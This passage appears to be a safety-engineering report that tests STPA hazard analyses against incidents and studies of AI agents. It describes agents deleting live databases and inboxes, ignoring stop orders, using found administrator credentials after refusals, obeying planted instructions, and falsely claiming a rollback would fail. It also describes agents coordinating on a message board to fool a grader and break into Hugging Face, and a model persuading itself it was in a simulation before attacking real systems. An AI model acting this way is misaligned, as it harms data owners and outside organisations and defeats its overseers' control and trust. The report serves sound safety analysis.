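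These low scores mean that neither paper would have given PocketOS much warning. They are not evidence of poor work, since both papers are about very different agents.

### How typical the case is

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing the files on a user's computer. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 of them are bug reports on GitHub. Zhong and colleagues analysed the impact of 207 reports, of which 158 describe confirmed harm and 49 describe a demonstrated attack. An AI agent applied most of the labels, and people reviewed them.

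| | Share of reports where the answer is known | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Overwrote data 44%, deleted it 39%, leaked secrets 17% | Deleted data |
| Where the harm fell | Outside the project 42% | Outside the staging task |
| How the agent reacted | Carried on unaware 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% | Apologised when asked |
| Recovery | Impossible in whole or part 40%, difficult 29%, easy 31% | Possible, with the provider's help |

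Most features of the PocketOS deletion are therefore common, apart from the apology. It is harder to judge how common its scale is, because the study covers files on a user's own machine and would have excluded a deletion at a cloud provider. People are more likely to report a wiped drive than a file they restored in a minute, so 40% is probably too high for agent mistakes in general.

The study also shows a gap in the coding-agent analysis that PocketOS doesn't. Overwriting is the most common kind of damage in the study, and it includes agents emptying files or replacing working code with placeholders. The nearest row in the analysis covers code that contains something harmful, such as a security hole, so it doesn't describe an emptied file well.

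Some deletions also come from mistakes in how a command is written. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because the shell treats that character as the path to the home directory. UCA-7.1 fits because the result went far beyond the task. But neither of its linked causes applies, since the agent had understood the task and wasn't using information from the wrong context. Zhong and colleagues found 27 reports in which the agent understood the task but used a tool incorrectly.

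The model was a contributing cause in 168 of the 290 reports, and the harness (the program that carries out the model's tool calls) was one in 218, so at least 96 reports involve both. A common harness failure was to block an action through one tool but allow it through the shell. For example, an agent that couldn't read a file with the built-in tool could print the same file with a shell command.

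As a remedy, they built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lets the agent undo its own mistakes. Agents corrected themselves in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the file system held the changes in the other three for the user to review. It would not have protected PocketOS, whose data was on someone else's servers, but Railway's 48-hour delay works on the same principle.

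*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* recounts a failure two months before PocketOS that also involved a cloud provider. In February 2026, an agent at DataTalks.Club was moving the company's infrastructure when it ran a command to destroy everything listed in an out-of-date record of the system. The command deleted the live database and its automatic backups. The data was restored a day later from a copy that Amazon's support team held internally.

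Carlucci and colleagues have a scenario type for this, GLS-18, in which a controller acts on feedback that used to be accurate. Their table links it to engineers who mismanage the agent and to an agent that fails to write code, but not to an agent that runs a shell command, which is the agent's most destructive action. The table has the same gap for GLS-33.

### What decides how much data a mistake destroys

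The same database study tested whether the damage depends more on the model or on the database. The experimenters first ran 22 scripted mistakes, such as deleting a table, on four common databases without any AI. Without preparation, almost every mistake that destroyed data did so permanently on all four. With each vendor's minimum recommended backup in place, the experimenters could undo every loss of protected records. They took the backup just before the mistake, so the result shows that the recommended backups work, but not how much recent data a real company would lose.

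They then gave live agents tasks with hidden dangers, in 9,468 trials on nine databases. For example, an agent might be asked to free up disk space, or to clean up staging when it could also access the live data. The main outcome was whether protected records were still missing after the database's own recovery features had been tried. With default settings, records were still missing in none of 432 trials on Cassandra and in about 15% on MySQL and SQLite.

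Cassandra's agents were no more careful and destroyed protected records in 62 of the 432 trials, but the experimenters restored all of the records from the snapshots Cassandra takes before it empties or deletes a table. They added this recovery test after seeing their first results and ran it seconds after the damage, so it is less certain that a company would recover as well from a mistake it noticed weeks later.

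The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database. With default settings, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across models. The spread between databases was 1.13 times the spread between models (95% interval 0.96 to 2.39), which is not a clear difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the losses came mainly from the agent's choices or mainly from its surroundings.

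Two results are directly relevant to PocketOS. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the only protected records lost were in a backup copy kept beside the original data. Most of these trials came from a task in which the agent had to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. Keeping a backup where the agent can delete it is a weakness even when the agent follows its instructions.

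The other result concerns an administrator's password that the experimenters had placed in a table agents could read. Across 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, agents saw the password in 106 and used it in 24. In 18 of those 24, the task required a change that the agent's own account couldn't make. After being refused, the agent looked around, found the password and made the change as administrator. Two of the 24 trials ended in permanent loss.

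These counts came from a later look at the data. In the one task designed to test for this behaviour, no agent found the password, although agents guessed at other logins in 127 of 288 trials. The pattern still supports the wider reading of H-1, because limiting an agent's own account does little if the agent can reach a more powerful credential. In the scripted tests, restricted permissions prevented none of the three deletions that used a found credential.

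The study has important limits for this comparison. It used only small models that run on a laptop, and it did not test cloud APIs or the deletion of whole volumes. The experimenters also make a database tool, which they disclose.

### Why an ordinary error can lead to a workaround

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested the step that seems to have started the PocketOS failure. They gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or fetching a web page. The environment could produce seven kinds of ordinary error, such as a missing file or a lack of permission to read it. Each task also had a version without the error. Nobody attacked the agents or gave them malicious instructions.

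In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (65%), the agent did something the study rated as medium or high risk. In 406 successful runs without an error, the same procedure found only one such action. The comparison leaves out error-free runs that failed, but the gap is far too large for that omission to explain it.

A language model did the rating. It agreed with human experts on the type of behaviour in 96.5% of the cases they checked, and a second model agreed with it on whether a run contained unsafe behaviour 82% of the time. The exact figure of 65% is therefore less certain than the effect.

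In one scenario, the task required a protected file that only an administrator could open. The study recorded 44 cases of GPT-5 agents raising their own privileges in 72 runs. In another run, an agent that lacked permission for a file searched the machine, found that it could act as administrator, and printed all the stored settings, including the secret it was looking for and the experimenters' OpenAI access key. This is close to what Crane describes, although nothing was deleted.

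Jha and colleagues attribute the unsafe behaviour to how the agent responds to the error. They argue that agents have learned to complete tasks but not when to stop, and they found that more reasoning effort did not reduce the behaviour. However, their experiment changed the agent's environment, and it showed that a harmless fault there can make an agent much more dangerous. Both the error and the agent's response are needed to explain the result, because the error did no damage by itself and the same agents rarely misbehaved without it.

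Much of the behaviour in the study was searching too widely, contacting strangers or making false claims. The study is therefore good evidence that an agent can respond to a failed credential by searching for another, but weaker evidence that it can go on to delete a volume with a token it finds. The lesson for an STPA analyst is to include failed logins, missing files and refused commands among the contexts for every action the agent can take.

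## Instruction conflicts and instructions that lost their force

According to Crane, PocketOS's project configuration contained explicit safety rules, and the agent deleted the database anyway. An agent may break a written rule that it still has, lose the rule from the text it is working from, or obey other text, in a file or on a web page, as if the user had written it. These failures have different causes, so an analysis that anticipates one may miss the others.

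### The code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune reported that the agent wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to the live system. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database.

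In the comparison with Carlucci and colleagues, Lemkin counts as the engineer. Replit's staff also count as the engineer for permissions, because the model includes nobody else who can change them.

| Causal element | Who reports it | Closest entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's development work used the live site's database. | Masad | None | Outside the structure |
| The agent held credentials that could change live data. | Follows from Masad's account | UCA-3.1: the engineer does not change permissions that exceed the task | Anticipated |
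| It acted against repeated instructions to change nothing without permission. | Lemkin | UCA-7.1: the agent runs commands beyond the scope of its task | Anticipated |
| Nobody had to approve each command. | Follows from Lemkin's account | H-2: the agent's output goes into use without an effective independent check | Covered only in general |
| Potential: the task seemed to need a change to the database. | The agent | GLS-9: the agent's idea of the task is broader than its user's | Anticipated |

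The analysis covers two of the four known elements, or three of five if the potential one is counted. It was published 11 months after the deletion, so this comparison tests only whether the analysis captures the elements of the failure, not whether it could have predicted them.

UCA-7.1 fits the broken freeze because changing live data is outside the scope of any task during a freeze, but it would fit just as well if nobody had declared one. UCA-6.3b is more specific. It describes an agent that writes code after the engineer has told it to stop, and the analysis gives it a plausible cause, GLS-10, in which an agent has learned to prioritize finishing the task over stop signals. However, Lemkin describes an agent that ran commands, and the timing cell for shell commands is empty. GLS-10 isn't linked to UCA-7.1 either. A coder who counted a database command as code would get a much better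 match for the same data loss.

It isn't clear that the agent knowingly broke the freeze. Its explanation that it panicked when its queries came back empty is weak evidence, as any agent's confession is. In the replay by Wang, Alam and colleagues, agents wiped the same kind of records by running ordinary tests on a shared database. If that is what happened to Lemkin, the agent may not have recognised that it was changing live data, and a stronger instruction would have made no difference.

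The constraint for H-1 would have helped in either case. It requires the company to manage the agent's permissions throughout a task, so Replit would have had to remove the agent's write access when the freeze began. Anyone could have checked beforehand whether it had. Masad's remedies were similar: automatic separation of development and production databases, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

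After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. The table leaves out the agent's claim because it didn't contribute to the deletion. GLS-12 in the analysis fits the claim well. It describes false or fabricated feedback, and one of its links is to an engineer who fails to correct the agent. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

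The two scenarios by Barrett and colleagues in which an agent disregards a clear order don't match the Replit case. Both depend on a conflict between the order and another of the agent's aims, and nobody has reported such a conflict at Replit.

### How often agents exceed a harmless request

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents do more than a harmless task calls for. The study ran four products (Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) with six models on 500 scenarios, about 7,500 runs in all. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the live system's credentials. A cautious agent would remove the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four products deleted the settings file.

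Each scenario has traps like this one, and fixed rules check the recorded commands and remaining files to see whether the agent fell into any. The rules flag too many runs. When people relabelled 50 runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 flagged and found no others that should have been flagged.

The experiment also tested whether telling the agent what is out of bounds helps. For 76 scenarios, Claude Code received the same request with and without a statement of what the user had consented to. The main set of 500 scenarios also varied how clearly the text stated the limits, but it changed four other features at the same time.

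| Scenarios, all with Claude Code | Limits stated | Limits not stated |
|---|---|---|
| 76 pairs, GLM-4.6 model | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| 76 pairs, MiniMax-M2.7 model | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| 76 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 model | 3.9% | 15.8% |
| Main set, GLM-4.6 model | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| Main set, MiniMax-M2.7 model | 10.1% | 13.2% |

Stating the limits made a large difference in the pairs but almost none in the main set, where chance could easily explain the gap. Qu and colleagues regard the result for the pairs as an upper bound because they chose those scenarios by hand. That result is also unstable, since MiniMax's 21.1% fell to 6.6% with a different random seed. An explicit instruction probably restrains an agent, but it is hard to say how much.

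The main set is the better guide to failures like Replit's. Even when the text stated what was out of scope, the rules flagged 10% to 12% of runs, although some of those flags will be false alarms. In one published example, an OpenHands agent had an explicit list of limits and a file marked "do not delete", but it deleted the file along with the rest of the folder.

The product seemed to matter more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but only 1.1% inside OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands asking the user before it continues. That explanation is doubtful because they had switched off confirmation prompts in every product.

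A second benchmark, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reverses the ranking. It ran the same four products with five models. OpenHands overstepped most, in 36% of runs on average, while the other three averaged between 11% and 16%. The rate across all 10,000 runs was 19.5%.

Qu and colleagues call that figure an elicitation rate because SNARE repeatedly uses the kinds of scenario that have triggered the most failures and adds pressure, such as a message that a demo starts in five minutes or a claim that the request comes from a senior executive. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

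SNARE also counts any added or deleted file as overstepping, even if the user would have been happy with the change. This rule probably accounts for most of the 19.5%, since the traps alone caught only between 1.6% and 6.5% of runs on average in the logs that track them. It may also explain why OpenHands did so badly. Twenty-six scenarios triggered in at least 80% of the product and model combinations tested on them. The user's text explicitly forbade the action in seven of these scenarios and explicitly allowed it in six, although a measure of disobedience should trigger much less often when the action is allowed.

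The scenarios are more useful to an STPA analyst than the rates. Both benchmarks sort overstepping into 24 types, and many include the kind of context that UCA-7.1 lacks. In one, the agent must choose between two databases called "users_test" and "users_prod". In another, a certificate error blocks the agent, and disabling the check is the quickest way to continue. Each could become a row in an analysis, and the first would fill the gap noted earlier for commands sent to the wrong database.

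### An instruction lost in a summary

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails. Willison (2026) quotes her posts on his weblog and includes her screenshot, which shows the agent running one deletion command after another. Over three minutes, she asked it what it was doing and then ordered it three times to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer hosting it.

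Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox. This may overstate the damage, since a comment in one of the commands limits the deletion to emails from before 15 February that were not on a list to keep.

Yue attributes the failure to compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary. She says the size of the inbox triggered it and her instruction was lost. She had used the same routine for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. The deletion and the ignored messages are well supported, because she saw them happen and the screenshot shows them. The lost instruction is only "potential", because she has not published logs that would show what the summary contained.

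Losing the instruction to wait doesn't fully explain the failure either, because something still had to prompt the agent to delete emails. One possibility is a leftover "be proactive" instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had removed every such instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. Another possibility is that the summary kept the plan to delete emails and dropped the condition attached to it.

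| Causal element | Who reports it | Closest entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential: compaction removed the instruction to wait. | Yue | None | Missed inside the structure |
| The agent deleted emails when Yue had asked only for suggestions. | Yue and her screenshot | UCA-7.1 | Anticipated |
| The agent had the power to delete emails, which its task did not need. | Follows from the deletion | UCA-3.1 | Anticipated |
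| It carried on after three orders to stop. | Yue's screenshot | GLS-23: shutdown depends on the agent's cooperation | Anticipated |
| Yue could not stop it from her phone. | Yue | UCA-1.1: the engineer does not kill an agent that no longer responds to chat | Anticipated |
| Yue had tested the routine only on a small inbox. | Yue | H-5: the problem lies beyond the agent's validated range | Covered only in general |

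Carlucci and colleagues anticipated four of the six elements, again as capture. UCA-7.1 and UCA-3.1 are as broad here as they were for PocketOS, but the two entries about stopping the agent are specific and fit well. Yue could only send messages from the phone, and these could stop the agent only if it read and obeyed them.

Both entries are in the engineer's control loop, so a coder who looked only at the agent's rows would find the empty timing cell for shell commands and wrongly record a miss. The constraint for H-8, that nothing in the deployment may prevent an emergency shutdown, would have limited the damage. Yue could have checked it in advance by trying to stop the agent from her phone.

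The analysis leaves the duration column empty, so it misses what makes this case unusual. STPA's fourth type of unsafe control action, stopping too soon or lasting too long, applies to commands that have to stay in force, such as "do nothing until I tell you to." If compaction removed that instruction, the command stopped too soon. Leaving the column empty makes sense if a chat command is treated as a one-time message, but a standing instruction has to last as long as the task to protect anything.

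Unlike a thermostat setting, an instruction to an agent can lapse without anyone changing it, because it lasts only while its text, or an adequate summary of it, remains in the model's context. For each standing instruction, an analyst should therefore ask what could remove it before the task ends, such as compaction, a new session or a handover to another agent.

The OpenClaw incident tests how well the two earlier analyses anticipated failures. Barrett and colleagues anticipated one of the six elements: their row about overseers who withdraw an inadequate agent too late fairly describes Yue's run to her computer. Their analysis does not cover an instruction that the agent receives and then loses. Doshi and colleagues anticipated none of the six, although they cover the deletion in general terms, as they did for PocketOS.

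Their proposed software would make the user confirm risky tool calls. It would probably have stopped the deletion, because compaction can't remove a check that was never in the agent's context. They warn that people stop paying attention to prompts when they get too many, but a request to delete most of an inbox should be rare enough that the user would read it carefully.

### When feedback works as a command

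An agent can also receive instructions that its user never gave. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and publish their contents. They don't say whether a real owner lost anything, so the case doesn't meet the inclusion rules for a full comparison. It does raise a problem for the way STPA describes a system.

In most machines, commands and feedback are physically different. An altimeter can show a pilot a false height, but it can't send a command to land. An agent receives both commands and feedback as text. Doshi and colleagues point out that software often adds tool output directly to the model's context, where it can influence everything the model does next.

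Suppose a customer of the invented shop types a request into their account's delivery notes, asking whoever moves the records to email a copy to a certain address first. The agent prints a few rows to check its work and then sends the email. Its feedback was correct, because the database does contain those words, and its beliefs about the database are correct too. But the agent's goal has changed, and in STPA that goal is supposed to come from a controller above the agent.

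Yue's agent took some of its legitimate instructions from files, so a rule that the agent must never follow text it finds in a file would be too simple. In some scenarios in the two benchmarks, the user's limits are also in a file, the README (which introduces a software project), and the agent is supposed to respect them. In others, the README contains a planted instruction that the agent is supposed to ignore. The correct response depends on who wrote the text and what authority they have, and the agent may not be able to tell either from the text alone.

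Results differ between the benchmarks on how often agents obey planted text. In a repeat run of the first benchmark, the planted-text scenarios triggered in 8% of runs with Gemini CLI and in none with the other three products. In SNARE, one scenario with an instruction in a README triggered in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and model tested on it. That scenario involves writing documentation, so the rule about added files may explain some of those results.

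None of the published analyses of agent deployments treats planted text as a command. Carlucci and colleagues have two scenario types that come close. GLS-12, which covers false or fabricated feedback, seems to fit an attacker's text, but all its links are to human controllers. GLS-13 is linked to out-of-scope shell commands, but it describes information that was accurate in its original context. It would fit an agent that mistakenly follows setup instructions meant for another project, but not an attacker's text, which has no original context in which it was accurate.

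Their background material lists commits, messages, file edits and forwarded emails as channels open to the agent, but treats them as ways for agents to communicate and for the company to monitor the agents. It doesn't cover what an outsider might send in. The outsider in the GitHub case has no counterpart among the three controllers, so the planted instruction would be "outside the structure". What the agent did next would still match UCA-7.1.

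Barrett and colleagues exclude malicious people from their scope, so they don't represent planted text. Doshi and colleagues have no control structure, but their labels could let software keep private data off a public page whether or not the agent was following someone's instruction. The software wouldn't need to determine what counts as a command, but this protection wouldn't stop an agent from obeying a planted instruction to delete files, since deleting them leaks nothing.

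STPA can express all this once the analyst draws the missing path, as its defenders can point out. Leveson and Thomas require only that a controller have some way to send a command, and anyone who can write text that the agent will read meets that condition. The analyst can add a controller called "author of outside text", give it the control action "instruct the agent", and continue the analysis as usual. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* does something close to this with the system descriptions that other people supply.

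Adding an extra controller is also better than adding an entry for misleading feedback, because the two lead to different remedies. The natural fix for misleading feedback is to check that it is true, and the delivery note in the shop would pass that check. The fix for an unauthorised controller is to limit what it can make the agent do. The shop could, for example, remove the agent's ability to send email while it reads customers' text.

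The reply is a much weaker defence of the published analyses. STPA's four types of unsafe control action are complete only for the commands that the analyst has listed, and none of the method's four steps prompts the analyst to list a database printout as a command. Analysts will draw that path only if they already know about planted instructions, and will otherwise draw an ordinary feedback arrow. Here the method records what the analyst knows about language models more than it adds to that knowledge.

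A small change to the procedure would fix much of this. The analyst could also treat each feedback arrow into a language model as a possible command and apply the four types of unsafe control action to it. The shop's agent receives feedback from two databases, so this would add two control actions to the existing four and raise the number of scenario templates from 64 to 96. That is a real increase in work, and it would be much larger for an agent that reads web pages and email, but the analyst could group outside sources by who can write to them. The grouping would also be useful in itself, since few companies are likely to have a list of everyone who can put text in front of their agents.

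## Failures that reached other organisations or involved many agents

An agent can also take instructions from another agent. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged messages during a security test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach became public on 16 July. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations.

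Carlucci and colleagues published in June, and the newest dated source they cite is from May, so both disclosures came after every analysis in this comparison. These cases therefore test foresight, but only partly, because the sources behind the coding-agent analysis already described an Anthropic model that had escaped its restrictions and reached the internet.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a known weakness and has to exploit that weakness. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran in sandboxes, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, because the company wanted to measure everything the models could do. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a package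 store they all shared.

The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. They noticed one another's activity in the package store and began using it as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many hoped to learn from Hugging Face's data how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it.

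Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's live dataset service and copied four private code repositories. They also stored stolen material in a customer's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and took over a container that a customer was renting from the cloud provider Modal.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reads the technical report as an account of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The dates support that reading:

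- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents on the internet when they weren't allowed to be.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the package store had crashed, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store with some fixes and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.
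- On 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

For the comparison with Carlucci and colleagues, the researchers who ran the test count as the engineer, and OpenAI's incident responders count as the safety and security team.

| Causal element | Who reports it | Closest entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. | OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues | H-5: the problem lies beyond the agent's validated range | Covered only in general |
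| The package store let agents leave messages for one another. | OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues | None | Outside the structure |
| Agents recruited and directed one another. | Wijk and colleagues | None | Outside the structure |
| Agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. | OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues | UCA-7.1: the agent runs commands beyond the scope of its task | Anticipated |
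| Responders let the run continue on 27 June. | OpenAI | UCA-4.1: the safety team does not kill an agent whose output is dangerous | Anticipated |
| OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July while agents could still get out. | OpenAI | H-4: the safeguards do not match the model's capabilities | Covered only in general |
| OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning mainly in coding work, so nobody saw the attack in time. | OpenAI | UCA-4.3a: the safety team kills the agent too late | Anticipated |
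| Hugging Face's systems had flaws, and some users' credentials were public. | OpenAI | None | Outside the structure |

The analysis anticipated three of the eight elements. Wijk and colleagues note that agents could use the main message board with only the permissions they needed to install packages, so the package store does not match UCA-3.1, which covers excessive permissions. Reducing those permissions would have stopped the agents from doing their work, so the remedy was to change the store.

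The three elements about OpenAI's oversight are based on the company's own account. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess the safeguards or OpenAI's response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. The company's account of its oversight is easier to believe because it mostly reflects badly on the company.

### Too fast for oversight, or seen and not stopped

The breach also seems to fit H-6, in which the agent works faster than its overseers can react. The agents found usable Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July and were reading confidential data from Hugging Face's servers within 19 hours. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July.

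But on 27 June OpenAI had an alert, knew which test it came from and had two weeks before the breach began, so speed doesn't explain what happened that day. A company that blamed H-6 would slow its agents down or speed up its alerts, and neither would help if the people who received the alert decided the run could continue.

The technical report doesn't give a reason for that decision. GLS-1 describes a controller who sees accurately what is happening but whose idea of a threat doesn't include it. Strange behaviour inside a hacking test may well have looked like a sign that the test was working. GLS-1 is therefore a plausible cause and counts as "potential".

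OpenAI now says that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It is judging in hindsight, after improving the monitor with this attack in mind. A new rule may matter more. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the run continue.

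Carlucci and colleagues also link none of their 16 unsafe control actions by humans to H-6, not even the one about a safety team that kills the agent too late. An analyst who started from that action would therefore never reach the constraint that requires oversight to be faster than the agent.

H-4 is just as general, but its recovery constraint closely fits the restart of 7 July. It requires the company to halt the model if an agent has outrun its safeguards and caused a loss, and to keep it halted until somebody has validated the safeguards against what the model has shown it can do. By 5 July, OpenAI had lost control of part of its infrastructure, which is one of the six losses in the analysis. Anyone could have asked on 7 July whether the validation had taken place.

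The constraint for H-5 is less useful here. A capability test is meant to find an agent's validated range, so a company that followed the constraint literally could never run one.

Barrett and colleagues cover the restart better, with a row for overseers who mistakenly put an agent back into service. Their rows about missing or late withdrawal fit two more elements, so they also anticipated three of the eight, six months or more in advance. A strict coder could object that OpenAI had repaired the package store and not the agent, or that their paper covers only systems in operation. Even so, Carlucci and colleagues' analysis has no control action for restarting an agent, and this case suggests that it needs one.

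Doshi and colleagues anticipated none of the eight. Their calendar agent has no shell, no overseers and no fellow agents.

### Agents that direct other agents

The agents on the message board soon became loosely organised. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed its assignments on, and nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random had received assignments that originated with it. Agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another. Some recruited agents that were near the end of their run, pressing them to take part in experiments that would probably ruin the recruited agents' scores.

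One agent tells another to start, wait or stop, and the second often complies, then reports back. In STPA's terms, these instructions are control actions. The coding-agent analysis can't represent them because its control structure contains a single agent, which takes orders only from people.

An analyst would not have to draw 1,200 controllers to fix that. One extra controller called "other agents", with the control action "assign a task", would be enough to produce rows such as these:

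- Another agent assigns work that lies outside the test, and the agent accepts it.
- Another agent tells the agent to sacrifice its own task for the group.

These rows need different remedies from UCA-7.1. Limiting one agent's commands does little about a stolen credential that a different agent has found and posted. The obvious remedy is to stop agents from writing anywhere other agents will read, unless someone has decided to allow it.

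It is harder to say how much the agents' influence on one another mattered. Some evidence suggests a large effect. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they wanted to help the group's cheating research and were inclined to help their "peers". The attack also depended on credentials and methods that one agent found and hundreds then used.

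But the agents might have misbehaved independently, because they ran similar models and many had the same kind of impossible task. In May, one agent searched Hugging Face for a missing file and tried a stranger's exposed credential, apparently without prompting from another agent. Nobody has published the natural control, a run of the same test without the message board. The percentages from Wijk and colleagues are approximate because AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", did much of the reading.

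Most likely, single agents were already willing to use credentials that weren't theirs, and the board made a much larger attack possible. If so, an analysis of a single agent would predict the kind of misconduct but not its scale.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). These failures required neither cooperation between agents nor an escape.

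In each test, the agent had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the agent took and used that company's credentials. Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on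 the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

The remaining model, which Anthropic uses only for research, broke into another company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic says the three incidents may indicate that newer models behave better, but warns that they are unrelated and too few to establish this.

| Causal element, as Anthropic reports it | Closest entry | Verdict |
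|---|---|---|
| The test machines could reach the internet, which the test did not need. | UCA-3.1: the engineer does not change permissions that exceed the task | Anticipated |
| Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access. | None | Outside the structure |
| The prompt told the agent that there was no internet access. | None | Missed inside the structure |
| The prompt did not limit where the agent could search. | GLS-9: the agent's idea of the task is broader than its user's | Anticipated |
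| The agents attacked real organisations. | UCA-7.1 | Anticipated |
| Nobody was watching the runs closely enough to stop them. | UCA-4.1 | Anticipated |
| The organisations had weak passwords and unprotected entry points. | None | Outside the structure |

Carlucci and colleagues anticipated four of the seven elements, but two of those matches depend on how the coder reads "scope". The agent's prompt contained an instruction to break in and no limits, so the attacks were arguably within the task as written. The table uses the scope Anthropic intended, as GLS-9 does. A coder who used the wording of the prompt instead would count only two matches.

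The false statement in the prompt is the most informative miss. The analysis has rows for chat commands that are absent, unnecessary, early or late, but none for a command that contains a false statement. GLS-13 comes close, since it describes information that was accurate in another context, and most of Anthropic's tests really are cut off from the internet. But Anthropic doesn't report that anyone copied the sentence from another test.

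Analysts using STPA usually trace a controller's false beliefs to its feedback. Here the feedback was mostly accurate, and the false belief came from the instruction. An analyst working on a language model should therefore look for factual claims in each prompt and ask what the agent would do if one of them were wrong. Somebody could have tested the claim in this instruction in minutes by trying to open a web page from one of the machines.

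The model omits both Irregular and Hugging Face, but the reasons for omitting Irregular are less obvious. Anthropic chose Irregular as its testing partner and could inspect the test environment. Under Leveson and Thomas's rule, that partial control puts a testing partner inside the control structure, with a control action such as "provide the test environment". Applying STPA's four types of unsafe control action to it quickly gives the needed row, in which the partner provides a connected machine for a test that assumes an isolated one.

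One existing entry, GLS-6, describes a controller who assumes that another controller is dealing with a problem, but it doesn't count as a match. It seems to fit two companies that each left the network settings to the other, but Anthropic says only that there was a misunderstanding. GLS-6 is also linked only to an engineer who doesn't correct the agent and a safety team that doesn't kill it.

Barrett and colleagues anticipated one of the seven elements, the overseers' failure to withdraw the agent. Doshi and colleagues again anticipated none.

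### When the victims found out

| | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11 to 13 July | From April |
| The agents' owner learned of it | 20 July | 24 July |
| The victims learned of it | By 13 July, on their own | 27 July, from Anthropic, for the two it could reach |
| It became public | 16 July | 30 July |

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July without knowing whose they were. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had told law enforcement about the intrusion. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies compared stolen credentials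 and found that they matched.

OpenAI told the victims within hours of learning what had happened, and Anthropic did so within three days. The long delays came before that, when neither company knew what its agents had done. Those delays can make a loss worse, because a company can't replace a stolen credential until it knows about the theft. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything.

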